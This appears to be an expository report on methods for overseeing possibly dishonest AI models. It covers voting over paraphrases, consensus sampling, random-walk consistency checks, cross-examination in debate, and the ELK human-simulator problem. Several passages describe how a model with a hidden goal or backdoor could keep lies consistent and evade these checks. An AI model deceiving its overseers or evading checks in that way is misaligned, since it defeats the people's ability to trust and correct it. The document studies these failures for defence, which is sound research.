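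In the drug trial, the answer could depend on how the question is translated into a formal statement. If "the conclusion follows" becomes "a one-sided test gives a p-value below 5%", the model can prove it, but if the translation specifies a two-sided test, the model can prove the opposite. A dishonest model would therefore only need to choose the translation to mislead the overseer, and whether that choice is fair is another question in ordinary language. Translation still helps the overseer, since a formal statement is often much shorter than its proof and people can concentrate on reading the statement.

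Many questions also have symmetries, which are changes that should leave the answer unchanged. The overseer can shuffle the 400 patient records, replace names with random codes, and swap the labels of the two groups throughout. This can remove some triggers completely. If the tax authority replaced names and other identifying details with random codes, the model could no longer recognise anyone on the secret list, provided the rest of the filing didn't reveal who they were.

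Symmetries can't hide the features that determine the answer. One of Bitween's equations shows this for softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. For two scores x and y, softmax gives the same value if we add the same random number r to both. The new query hides x and y but still reveals x − y, which determines the answer. A program that is wrong whenever x − y equals 3 will therefore be wrong on every randomised version of a query with that difference. Likewise, the patient records can be put in more than 10⁸⁶⁸ orders, but all of them show 30 heart attacks in one group and 44 in the other. Software testers use the same symmetries to look for contradictions, which doesn't require the queries to be independent of the question.

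The overseer can also break the question into subquestions, such as whether 30 cases in 200 and 44 in 200 differ by more than chance would explain. Without the report, this subquestion could be about almost anything, so the model can't detect that a drug's approval depends on the answer. If there are 20 subquestions, and the model gets 0.1% of questions wrong on the distribution each one is drawn from, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 2%.

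Other parts can't be separated from their context. Suppose the company excluded nine patients who stopped taking the drug after they developed chest pain. Whether this was reasonable depends on the drug, the disease and the trial's original plan, and a model that sees all of these can work out what is at stake. Someone also has to divide the question into parts. If the model does this, it can leave out the subquestion about the excluded patients, and the overseer may reach the wrong conclusion even if the model answers every other subquestion correctly.

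## What happens when paraphrases are put to a vote?

A vote over rewordings can correct only errors that depend on the wording. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The first model's errors are independent across wordings, while the second gets the same 20% of questions wrong in every wording. If an overseer asks each question in 15 wordings and accepts the majority answer, that answer is right about 99.6% of the time for the first model but only 80% of the time for the second.

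Most models fall between these extremes. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors in any two votes, not the ρ that measures the stability of a debate argument. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 independent votes, and however many votes there are, they never count as more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

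The accuracy of the vote also depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right in more than half of all possible wordings, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If it gets the question right in fewer than half, the vote will almost always be wrong. Each model in this table is right 80% of the time on average:

| How the errors are spread | ρ | Accuracy of a very large vote |
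|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on 7% of questions, right in 86% of wordings on the rest | 0.3 | 93% |
| Right in 56% of wordings on 45% of questions, always right on the rest | 0.3 | 100% |
| Right in a third of wordings on 30% of questions, always right on the rest | 0.58 | 70% |

The first two models have the same ρ, but voting removes all of the second model's errors and only about two thirds of the first's. Voting makes the third model worse.

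The proof behind a self-corrector rules this out, but nobody has such a proof for rewordings.

If a question has many possible answers, the right one wins the vote as long as it is more common than any single wrong one. Voting therefore works better when the wrong answers differ from one another.

An overseer can also collect votes by repeating the same question or by asking other models. Each method removes different errors, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the others.

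### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each question several times, and dropped paraphrases that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. The models ran without randomness, so a change in the answer had to come from the wording.

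The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, first with the original wording and then with a majority vote over all wordings.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 → 38.4 | 76.3 → 75.1 | 94.0 → 93.6 | 94.4 → 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 → 16.3 | 56.6 → 56.3 | 94.0 → 93.2 | 79.2 → 79.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 → 6.8 | 52.3 → 52.7 | 80.6 → 82.1 | 44.8 → 42.8 |
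| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 → 0.9 | 30.9 → 26.8 | 84.9 → 83.8 | 49.2 → 53.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.0 → 1.5 | 47.4 → 50.8 | 93.2 → 91.6 | 81.1 → 82.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.2 → 3.5 | 65.2 → 62.4 | 94.2 → 92.4 | 92.5 → 90.4 |

The vote did worse than the original wording in 39 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, better in 8 and equally well in 5. The differences ranged from a loss of 4.7 percentage points to a gain of 3.8.

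Voting did remove some errors, though. The models found the paraphrases harder than the originals, so it is fairer to compare the vote with the average accuracy across wordings. On GSM8K, where most models are usually right, the vote beat that average for all 13 models, by 2 to 5 points. On SimpleQA, where every model is usually wrong or declines to answer, the vote did worse than the average for 11 of the 13. This pattern is mathematically expected, since voting strengthens whichever result is already more common.

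On the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues applied the vote to grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted), so different wrong answers all counted as votes for "incorrect". Applying the vote to the answers themselves might have worked better.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the grades on many questions change. For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, the vote left accuracy unchanged at 16.9% but changed the grade on 23% of the questions.

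Faghih and colleagues had more success with self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes several versions of the question and then gives a single answer based on all of them. On a subset of SimpleQA, the share of questions answered correctly rose for six of seven models, for example from 39.4% to 41.8% for GPT-4.1. But all six also answered more questions overall and gave more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, so a smaller share of its answers were right.

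In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) separate errors that persist across prompts from random ones. They gave multiple-choice questions to 16 older open models. For most benchmarks they shuffled the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt, and for one they paraphrased the text. They count an answer as persistent if two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same option at least 80% of the time. This implies that one option gets at least 80% of the votes, so a vote would confirm it.

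Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often their answers change with the prompt. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both score about 35% on the medical benchmark Med-HALT, but changing the prompt changes Llama 2's answer on 61% of the questions and Llama 3's on 31%. On a question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct chooses tetracycline, which is risky in pregnancy, regardless of how the options are ordered. The base version of the model chooses different drugs depending on the order.

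Errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, were mostly persistent, while those on Med-HALT were much more often random. Voting over prompts can therefore do little to correct misconceptions.

### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. Self-consistency is the method of sampling several answers and keeping the most common one.

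Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that such a vote cannot remove. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all have the same wrong answer. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

Automatic detectors also do worse on self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy, one such detector, measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the samples agree whenever an error is self-consistent. More surprisingly, the AUROC of a classifier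 trained on the model's internal activations also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79.

Ganesh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested four detectors on three benchmarks. The detectors' average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six.

Reasoning before answering makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. Two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MATH-500, the chance of a match was 0.49 with reasoning and 0.30 without. When Althoubi counted only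 problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, the chance was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also makes the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so matching errors could decide the vote on fewer problems. In a wider comparison on MATH-500, moving from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Giving more weight to confident answers was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

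Voting can also reduce accuracy on hard problems. Althoubi cites a study by Bahuguna in which voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of graduate-level science problems for one small model and on 66% for another.

Nitarach tried to make the errors less correlated by giving the voters different instructions, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. The model, gpt-oss-120b, made eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level problems. With identical instructions, the vote solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. With three different mixtures of instructions, it solved 40, 40 and 38, which is within the normal variation between runs. The model solved only 36 to 39 problems when each of the three alternative instructions was used alone, so the mixtures also replaced some votes with weaker ones.

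The contest's hosts found that 20 attempts included the right answer for about 45.5 of the problems. An overseer who could recognise a right answer could therefore have gained more than one who only counted votes.

### Asking other models

Different models seem to share fewer of these errors. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B consistently makes the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B makes a self-consistent error. This is encouraging, but it covers a single pair of models, one five times as large as the other. The figure also excludes questions where Llama gives the same wrong answer most of the time but not always, which would still affect a vote.

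Tan and colleagues use the difference between models to find errors. They have a second model read the first model's answer, then combine a classifier trained on the second model's activations with one trained on the first's. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

A vote between two models can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it. With three or more, a majority can correct an error that only one model makes. Suppose every model is wrong on 10% of questions, and all the models share a fifth of those errors. If the other errors are independent, adding models can cut the error rate to about 2% but no further. Models trained on the same web pages may well share more errors than that, especially popular misconceptions.

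### Lies survive rewording

All of these experiments measured ordinary mistakes. A deliberate lie is the worst case for voting because it can depend on the question's meaning rather than its wording. In the drug trial example, a model with a hidden goal of getting the drug approved would falsely say that the company's conclusion follows from the data in response to all 15 paraphrases. The 15 votes would give the overseer no more evidence than a single vote.

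A unanimous vote can be evidence of a lie. Suppose a model lies on one yes-or-no question in 1,000, however it is worded, and on the rest has an independent 80% chance of being right in each wording. Over 15 wordings, its honest answers are unanimous only 3.5% of the time, but its lies always are. About 2.8% of unanimous answers are then lies, 28 times the overall rate. An overseer who assumed that all errors were independent would put the odds that a unanimous answer is right at about a billion to one. If the model's honest answers were instead right in 99% of wordings, most of them would be unanimous too, and only about 0.12% of unanimous answers would be lies.

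Voting removes triggers that depend on exact wording. It also helps against a model that lies about a question only 10% of the time, because with repeated sampling the honest answers outvote the lies. To win the vote, the model has to lie in more than half of its answers to that question, but this barely lowers its average accuracy because all of those answers concern one question. To defeat a self-corrector that makes two queries, it would have to lie on at least a quarter of all questions.

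### Requiring honest models to agree

Consensus sampling offers a guarantee even if some of the models produce deceptive outputs. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed it for harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an image. It relies on a language model's ability to calculate how likely it was to produce any given text. If one model gives an answer that the others would almost never have given, the procedure will probably reject it.

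The overseer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The procedure has up to R rounds:

1. Pick a model at random and have it answer the question.
2. Have each of the k models calculate the probability that it would have given this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.
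4. If no answer has passed after R rounds, abstain.

The guarantee is that for every question and every set U of bad answers:

Pr [ the accepted answer is in U ] ≤ R × (average probability of U among the s safest models)

The proof starts with a single round, in which the chance of producing and accepting a particular answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This is at most the average over any s models, including the safest ones. Running R rounds multiplies the risk by at most R. Since the bound holds for every set U, the overseer doesn't need to know which answers are lies.

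Suppose two of three models are honest and give the false answer to a yes-or-no question 1% of the time, while the third always gives it. Picking a model at random would produce the false answer 34% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 5, consensus sampling gives it about 1.9% of the time and abstains 3% of the time. A majority vote with one answer from each model would be wrong about 2% of the time, so consensus sampling adds little on such a simple question. It is more useful for long answers, where majority voting doesn't work because two models almost never produce exactly the same text.

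The bound applies to each question, but only if s of the models are safe on that question, so consensus sampling does not turn an average-case guarantee into a per-question one. If three models all lie on the same 0.1% of questions, the procedure will pass on the lies. To get a backdoor past it, an attacker has to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models, which is difficult if they come from separate developers. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), because one jailbreak often works on many models.

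Limiting how often the procedure abstains requires that more than half of the models be safe and that the safe models' answers overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the procedure abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ after R rounds. Bringing this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which multiplies the bound on risk by 44, so the safe models' probability of giving a bad answer must be far below 1 in 44. For long texts, the overlap may be exponentially small even if both models are honest and their answers have the same meaning, so short answers in a fixed format are much more promising.

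Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of an image model, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources also overlapped completely because they were the same model, and separately developed models would overlap less.

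A variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) abstains less often. If every round fails, it flips a coin to decide whether to return one of the rejected answers that came closest to passing. An overseer worried about lies may prefer no answer to one the procedure has rejected.

None of this provides the honest majority in the first place. In a talk about the work, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) says he has no answer for how to get good models.

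### Votes inside a debate

Debates use a kind of voting when a claim rests on many pieces of evidence. AISI warns that an AI could offer many arguments that look independent but come from the same source, which would make people overconfident. Its example is prover-estimator debate, whose proof assumed uncorrelated evidence under a condition called s-supportedness.

The corrected theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows for correlated errors. Each subclaim may be wrong with probability at most ε, and an argument is stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

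In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies on a drug support it, and ρ is 4. Suppose each study has a 10% chance of being wrong. If there are many studies and their errors are independent, the majority almost certainly holds. But the errors could be correlated, so that 40% of the time a random quarter of the supporting studies are all wrong, and the rest of the time none are. Each supporting study would still be wrong only 10% of the time, but the drug would lose its majority 40% of the time. The definition has to allow for this worst case, so the theorem covers correlated evidence but requires a larger ρ and stricter conditions on the debate.

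How much a majority proves still depends on whether the votes are independent. Suppose 60 of 90 studies report that a drug works, but 40 of those 60 used the same faulty blood test. A debate about what the studies report would correctly conclude that most of them support the drug, even though the sound ones are 30 to 20 against it. Somebody also has to check whether the studies share a source of error. AISI lists as open problems how to do this in practice and whether oversight methods such as debate could help.

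The human judgments at the end of a debate can be correlated too. AISI points out that people's biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, so a larger panel may repeat a mistake instead of outvoting it.

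## Can consistency checks turn one lie into many?

If an overseer only rewords a question, a model can stay consistent by repeating its lie. The model has more to keep track of if the overseer asks related questions that have different answers. Suppose it falsely reports that 20 of the 200 patients on the drug had a heart attack, when the true number is 30. To stay consistent, it must also report that 180 of them had none, and that the two groups had 64 heart attacks between them instead of 74. Each of these false answers affects what the model must say to further questions. If enough questions are connected in this way, the model can't keep one lie consistent without telling so many that it is no longer honest on average.

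### A random walk away from the question

We can treat each question as a point and link two questions whenever the overseer knows a consistency constraint on their answers. A link is exact if two right answers satisfy its constraint but a right answer and a wrong one never do. Two wrong answers may also satisfy it, as 20 and 180 do when the answers must add up to 200 and the right ones are 30 and 170.

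The overseer asks a question x₀, follows a random link to a second question, and continues for t links to an endpoint xₜ. The model answers every question along the way, and the overseer checks every link. In a well-connected network, the endpoint of a long walk has nearly the same distribution wherever the walk began. The overseer can set the probabilities of each step so that this distribution is μ, the distribution used in the average-case guarantee. The mixing error η is the largest gap, over all sets of questions, between the probability that the walk ends in the set and the set's probability under μ.

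A guarantee then follows from an elementary argument, which is made here and not taken from a published theorem. If the model's answer to x₀ is a lie:

Pr [ at least one link fails ] ≥ 1 − ε − η

Under μ, the model answers wrongly with probability at most ε, so its answer at the endpoint is wrong with probability at most ε + η. Suppose the endpoint answer is right. If the last link passes, the answer before it must also be right, because the link is exact. If every link passes, the same reasoning applies back to x₀, so the answer there must be right too. But that answer is a lie, so some link must fail.

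If a million equally likely questions are each linked to 16 others chosen at random, then for almost every such network, a standard bound puts the mixing error after 20 links below 0.1%. If the model is wrong on 1% of the questions, the overseer catches a lie about any question with probability at least 98.9%. To get a lie past half of all walks, the model would have to be wrong at the endpoints of half the walks, which would require wrong answers to almost half of the million questions.

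The layout of the network matters as much as its size. If the same million questions formed a ring, with links only between neighbours, a path of 20 links from any question could reach at most 41 of them. The mixing error would be above 99.99%, so the guarantee would be useless.

Exact links are demanding because, for yes-or-no questions, the overseer must know whether two answers are the same or opposite without knowing either one. A model that reversed every answer in such a network would pass every check, and only the average-case guarantee rules this out. The linearity test has the same gap.

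When answers are short, an overseer with exact links doesn't need the checks, because they can ask the model only about the endpoint and work backwards, trying each possible answer at every link until they reach x₀. This is a random self-reduction with a single query. The discrete logarithm has such a reduction, with links from b to b·g that raise the answer by 1, but nobody has found one for ordinary language. The checks help when the answers are too long to try every possibility. The model then has to supply the answers along the way, and the overseer only has to compare them.

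### The cost of false alarms

Now suppose each link wrongly flags a pair of honest answers 2% of the time, perhaps because the rule has an exception the overseer overlooked. If these mistakes are independent, a walk of 20 links avoids them all with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of honest walks raise a false alarm. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, the overseer catches about 99 of them but also flags about 3,300 honest answers, so only about 3% of the alarms are real.

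Lies elsewhere in the network make this worse. A walk that starts from an honest answer can reach a lie, and the alarm doesn't show which answer was false. If 1% of the answers along the way are scattered lies, the share of honest answers that set off an alarm rises from 33% to about 45%.

An overseer can reduce errors by repeating the walk, for example by taking 20 walks from the same question and flagging the answer only if at least 16 of them fail. If false alarms occur independently on each walk, this flags about 0.2% of honest answers and misses almost no lies, but it requires 400 extra questions for each question that matters. However, a rule that is wrong about a particular question is wrong on every walk that applies it to that question, so honest answers near several bad rules would look like lies however often the overseer repeated the test.

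### Where the argument breaks

Many rules that people can state with confidence hold in only one direction. If the drug group had at least 30% fewer heart attacks, it also had at least 20% fewer. A model that answers yes to the stronger claim and no to the weaker one fails this check. In the trial the reduction was 32%, so both answers should be yes. But a model could understate the drug's benefit by falsely answering no about 30%, truthfully answer yes about 20%, and still pass. The correct answer about 20% doesn't guarantee the correct answer about 30%, so the proof can't work backward through this link.

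Rules that involve three questions cause a different problem. For example, the number of heart attacks in a group is the sum of the numbers among men and women, and the overseer can split each of those by age, hospital and so on. If there are 20 levels of splits, each into two parts, a model that gives a false total needs only one false part at each level to keep the sums consistent, and can answer everything else truthfully. That is 21 lies, including the total, among about two million answers, an average error rate of 0.001%. An overseer who follows a random branch to the bottom reaches the false figure there about once in a million tries, and still has to recognise it as false.

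Consistency checks on estimates must allow some error, and these allowances can add up. Suppose an overseer asks for probabilities and lets each link pass if the answers are within two percentage points of what the rule requires. Over 20 links, a false answer of 60% can drift down to a true one of 20% without failing any check. Holland and colleagues address similar small distortions in debate by adding a sliding-window check for discrepancies that persist across rounds. This check gives the judge more work and limits only the particular strategy they study.

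Some questions have no useful links. Whether the company was right to exclude nine patients with chest pain is a matter of judgment, and the only exact links from it may lead to rewordings of the same question, in which case a walk would never reach a different one.

A small group of well-linked questions can be just as cut off. Suppose 1,000 of the million questions concern the drug trial, and only one in 100 of their links leads to another subject. A walk of 20 links that starts there leaves the group about 18% of the time. A model that gave consistent false answers about the trial would therefore go undetected on about 82% of these walks, while adding only 0.1% to its error rate. A walk of 500 links would almost certainly leave the group, but with a 2% false alarm rate per link, it would also flag practically every honest answer.

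Finally, the model might adapt each answer to the questions that came before it. The proof allows this in the middle of the walk, because it places no condition on the answers there. The overseer can therefore ask the first 20 questions in one session, provided the model answers the endpoint in a separate session with no access to the first. The endpoint by itself carries almost no information about x₀. If the two sessions can share information, the model can give a false answer at the endpoint that fits its earlier false answers.

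### Proofs by separately questioned provers

Complexity theorists use this kind of separation in multi-prover proofs. A weak checker questions two or more powerful, untrusted provers, which may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during the proof.

Suppose two provers claim that some assignment satisfies a long logical formula with three variables in each clause. The checker picks a random clause and asks one prover for the values of the clause's three variables. It asks the other prover for the value of one of those variables, chosen at random. It accepts if the three values satisfy the clause and the two provers agree on the shared variable.

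The prover that receives a single variable can't tell which clause the checker picked, so its answers form a fixed list of values. If every possible assignment breaks at least 10% of the clauses, the checker picks a broken one at least 10% of the time. The other prover must then change at least one of the three values to make the clause true, and the chance that the checker asked the first prover about a changed variable is at least one in three. Each round therefore exposes the lie with probability at least 1/30, and 136 rounds raise this to 99%. A single prover that saw both questions could give the changed value in both answers.

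In this game, separating the provers serves the same purpose as assuming a fixed function in self-correction. But separation alone doesn't turn one lie into many. If the best assignment broke only one clause in a million, the checker would need millions of rounds. In 1990, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund solved this problem by encoding the assignment as a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so a prover can't change one value without changing nearly all the others. Their theorem covers every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long but are easy to check relative to that length. A single prover can handle only PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Theorists believe NEXP is much larger.

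The protocol that Chen and colleagues designed for sources with low-degree replies uses the same effect with one prover. Suppose a model's conclusion rests on a million lookups in a database whose replies are given by a polynomial of degree 100. The model first commits cryptographically to two polynomials, one encoding its lookups and the other encoding the replies it claims to have received. The checker then compares the claimed reply with the database's real one at a single random point. If any of the million replies is false, the claimed and true polynomials can match at no more than about 100 million points. The checker picks from 2¹²⁸ points, so its chance of landing on one of those and missing the false reply is less than one in 10³⁰.

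One check is enough because the algebra turns one lie into many. Sums and implications in ordinary language don't do this, as the 21 lies about heart attacks show, so the overseer needs help finding the few checks that a false story fails.

### Cross-examination in debate

In a debate, an opponent who knows which hospital's figure is false can provide that help by leading the judge to it in 20 steps. A random walk would need about a million attempts. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed that debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can only make quick checks.

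This works only if the debater's story stays the same throughout the debate. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims. A judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. For instance, a dishonest debater might argue that the drug works because "patients who took the drug" had far fewer heart attacks, and because those patients were chosen purely by chance. Suppose the first claim is true only if the phrase leaves out the nine excluded patients, and the second only if it includes them. The debater can then defend whichever claim the opponent attacks by picking the meaning that makes it true.

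Cross-examination, which *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) credits to a 2020 paper by Barnes and Christiano, removes this freedom. A debater may question a separate copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate, and may show the judge the answers. Here, before deciding which statement to attack, the honest debater would ask the copy whether the phrase includes the nine patients. The copy can't know which answer will be convenient. If it answers yes, the honest debater attacks the claim about heart attacks, and if it answers no, the claim about chance. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

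With cross-examination, debate can settle every question in NEXP. Ordinarily, a debater can't commit to a proof with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, because the judge could never read it. A cross-examining opponent can find a few entries that break a rule, ask a separate copy of the debater for each one, and show the judge only those entries. The copies can't adjust their answers to one another, so the debater has to fix the whole proof in advance, just as the prover in the formula game has to fix a list of values.

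The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the broken entry. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that this leaves open whether real models could carry out the protocol efficiently and whether limited computing power might favour the dishonest side. Arguments with hidden flaws, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to handle, are a good reason to worry about the second possibility. Cross-examination makes a debater stick to one account, but an honest opponent still has to find the mistake in it.

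Separate copies can also do simpler tasks, such as generating random numbers. The protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse needs numbers that neither debater can rig, so each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is random and independent of the other.

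Unlike cross-examination, prover-estimator debate doesn't penalize inconsistency between subclaims. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will combine the two. AISI lists this as an open problem and asks whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could help.

### A reporter that is consistent and wrong

All of these methods work only if the false story contradicts some true statement it is checked against. The main objection to consistency checks is that this may never happen.

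In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, learns to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions about what is really going on. People provide the training answers, but only for cases simple enough that they can tell what happened from the video and the AI's actions.

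Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's internal model of the situation. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would mislead a person. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a perfect fake image of it, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

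Cross-examining the human simulator about that night would achieve little. It would say that nobody entered the vault and that the camera is working. Its answers are consistent because they all describe one coherent picture of the world, the one a sensible person would form from the evidence on the screen.

In terms of the random walk, the human simulator has a low error rate on the training questions, so the overseer needs a chain of exact links from the fake image to questions of that kind. But if such a chain existed, and the answers were as short as yes or no, people could work back along it from the questions they can answer and discover the theft themselves, so the fake would be detectable. If the fake is perfect, then, the overseer has no such chain, and the false answers form one of the closed groups that a walk can't leave. Christiano and colleagues suspect more generally that some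 cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth.

This leaves two cases where exact links could still be useful. First, people may be able to settle a question in principle but lack the time, so a model can do the work while they check the links. Second, some other argument, such as a theorem about debate, might limit the model's error rate on questions that people can't answer, and a walk could then end among those questions. Training on human answers alone doesn't limit that error rate.

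### Checks across many situations

Christiano and colleagues discuss a stronger check that compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. For example, the overseer could look for two nearly identical break-ins, with obvious tampering in one and none visible in the other. A reporter that describes tampering only in the first may be a human simulator.

Subtler checks look for odd correlations. Suppose the vault's AI sometimes accesses the same place in memory over and over. People can see this but don't know that it can corrupt the camera feed. In these cases, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the defences really save the diamond at 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People would have put both chances at 1%.

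When the diamond looks safe, a human simulator therefore treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations. Over many cases, it reports each about 25% of the time. But it reports both in well under 1% of cases, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator's answers don't show this correlation, because the two events are independent in the predictor's model. An overseer who penalised the correlation in training would favour the direct translator, without knowing what happened in any single case.

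A more sophisticated bad reporter could learn to pass this test as well. It would start with the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjust the answers to remove those correlations. To know which way to adjust, it has to know where people's expectations are wrong, and finding that out from the full predictor could take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues reply that it could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the human picture of the world has N parts, the intermediate model might have 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. Going through the predictor once would then take about 500,000 times as much computation as a million runs of the intermediate model.

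The intermediate model is the weakest part of this reply. It can correct only for mechanisms that it represents, and a model twice the size of the human one might miss most of what a predictor a trillion times larger has learned. If the tampering relied on something it missed, the odd correlation would remain. But the largest gaps between human expectations and the predictor's may also be the easiest to find, and those produce the most suspicious correlations. Training also weighs consistency against other things, such as speed, so it could still favor a reporter that fails a few checks but needs far less computation. The reply therefore shows that cheating could take little computation in some conceivable case, which is all Christiano and colleagues set out to show, but not that it would in a real model.

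Choosing the checks at random makes cheating harder, because the bad reporter has to prepare for exponentially many possible comparisons. At some point, answering honestly might take less computation than keeping false answers consistent. The random walk exploits the same uncertainty, but there the model's average error rate limits how often the model can be prepared. With consistency checks, the overseer can only hope that lying takes more computation. Christiano and colleagues call their own case against such checks far from watertight, and they think it quite possible that some check would give the direct translator a large advantage.

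Designing the checks is also hard. People have some mistaken beliefs about the world, and a direct translator would contradict some of them. A strict penalty for inconsistency with human expectations would punish this honest reporter and reward one that shares people's mistakes. This is more serious than the false alarms on a random walk, because training would push the model towards whatever the faulty checks reward.

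Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor represents the diamond at both times and connects the two, whereas a human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find coherent. If an overseer could trace the source of the agreement, they might be able to detect even a perfectly consistent false story. But Christiano and colleagues had no definition of a "reason" that a training process could use.

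Tests of a reporter's inner workings can also fail if those workings are disguised. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* responds to proposals from other researchers, some of which relied on the idea that a human simulator should also help with other tasks that involve predicting people. One counterexample in the report is a scrambled human simulator, which could do badly on those tasks and still answer the overseer's questions exactly as a person would.

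## What do consistency checks catch in practice?

Consistency checks can be useful even when nobody can prove that they expose every lie, and software testers have used them this way for decades. They call a consistency constraint a metamorphic relation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose correct output is hard to know. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a large network whose links work in both directions. If it reports a distance of 34 from c to a, nobody can easily tell whether a shorter route exists. But the distance from a to c must be the same, so if the program reports a different number for it, at least one answer is wrong.

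A correct answer can also help a tester find a bug. Suppose a program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly finds 25 in position 6, and a result checker would stop there. Chen, Cheung and Yiu then look up the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be in positions 5 and 7. Their example program has a bug that makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list, so it reports that both numbers are missing.

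### From a relation to a verdict

A metamorphic relation is a rule that if inputs are related in one way, the right outputs must be related in another. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give an example from natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. A paraphrase of the input should get the same answer. To test this, the tester takes an input from a dataset, has a language model paraphrase it, gives both versions to the model under test and compares the answers. In their example, GPT-4 answered "neutral" to one version and "entailment" to the other, so the test failed.

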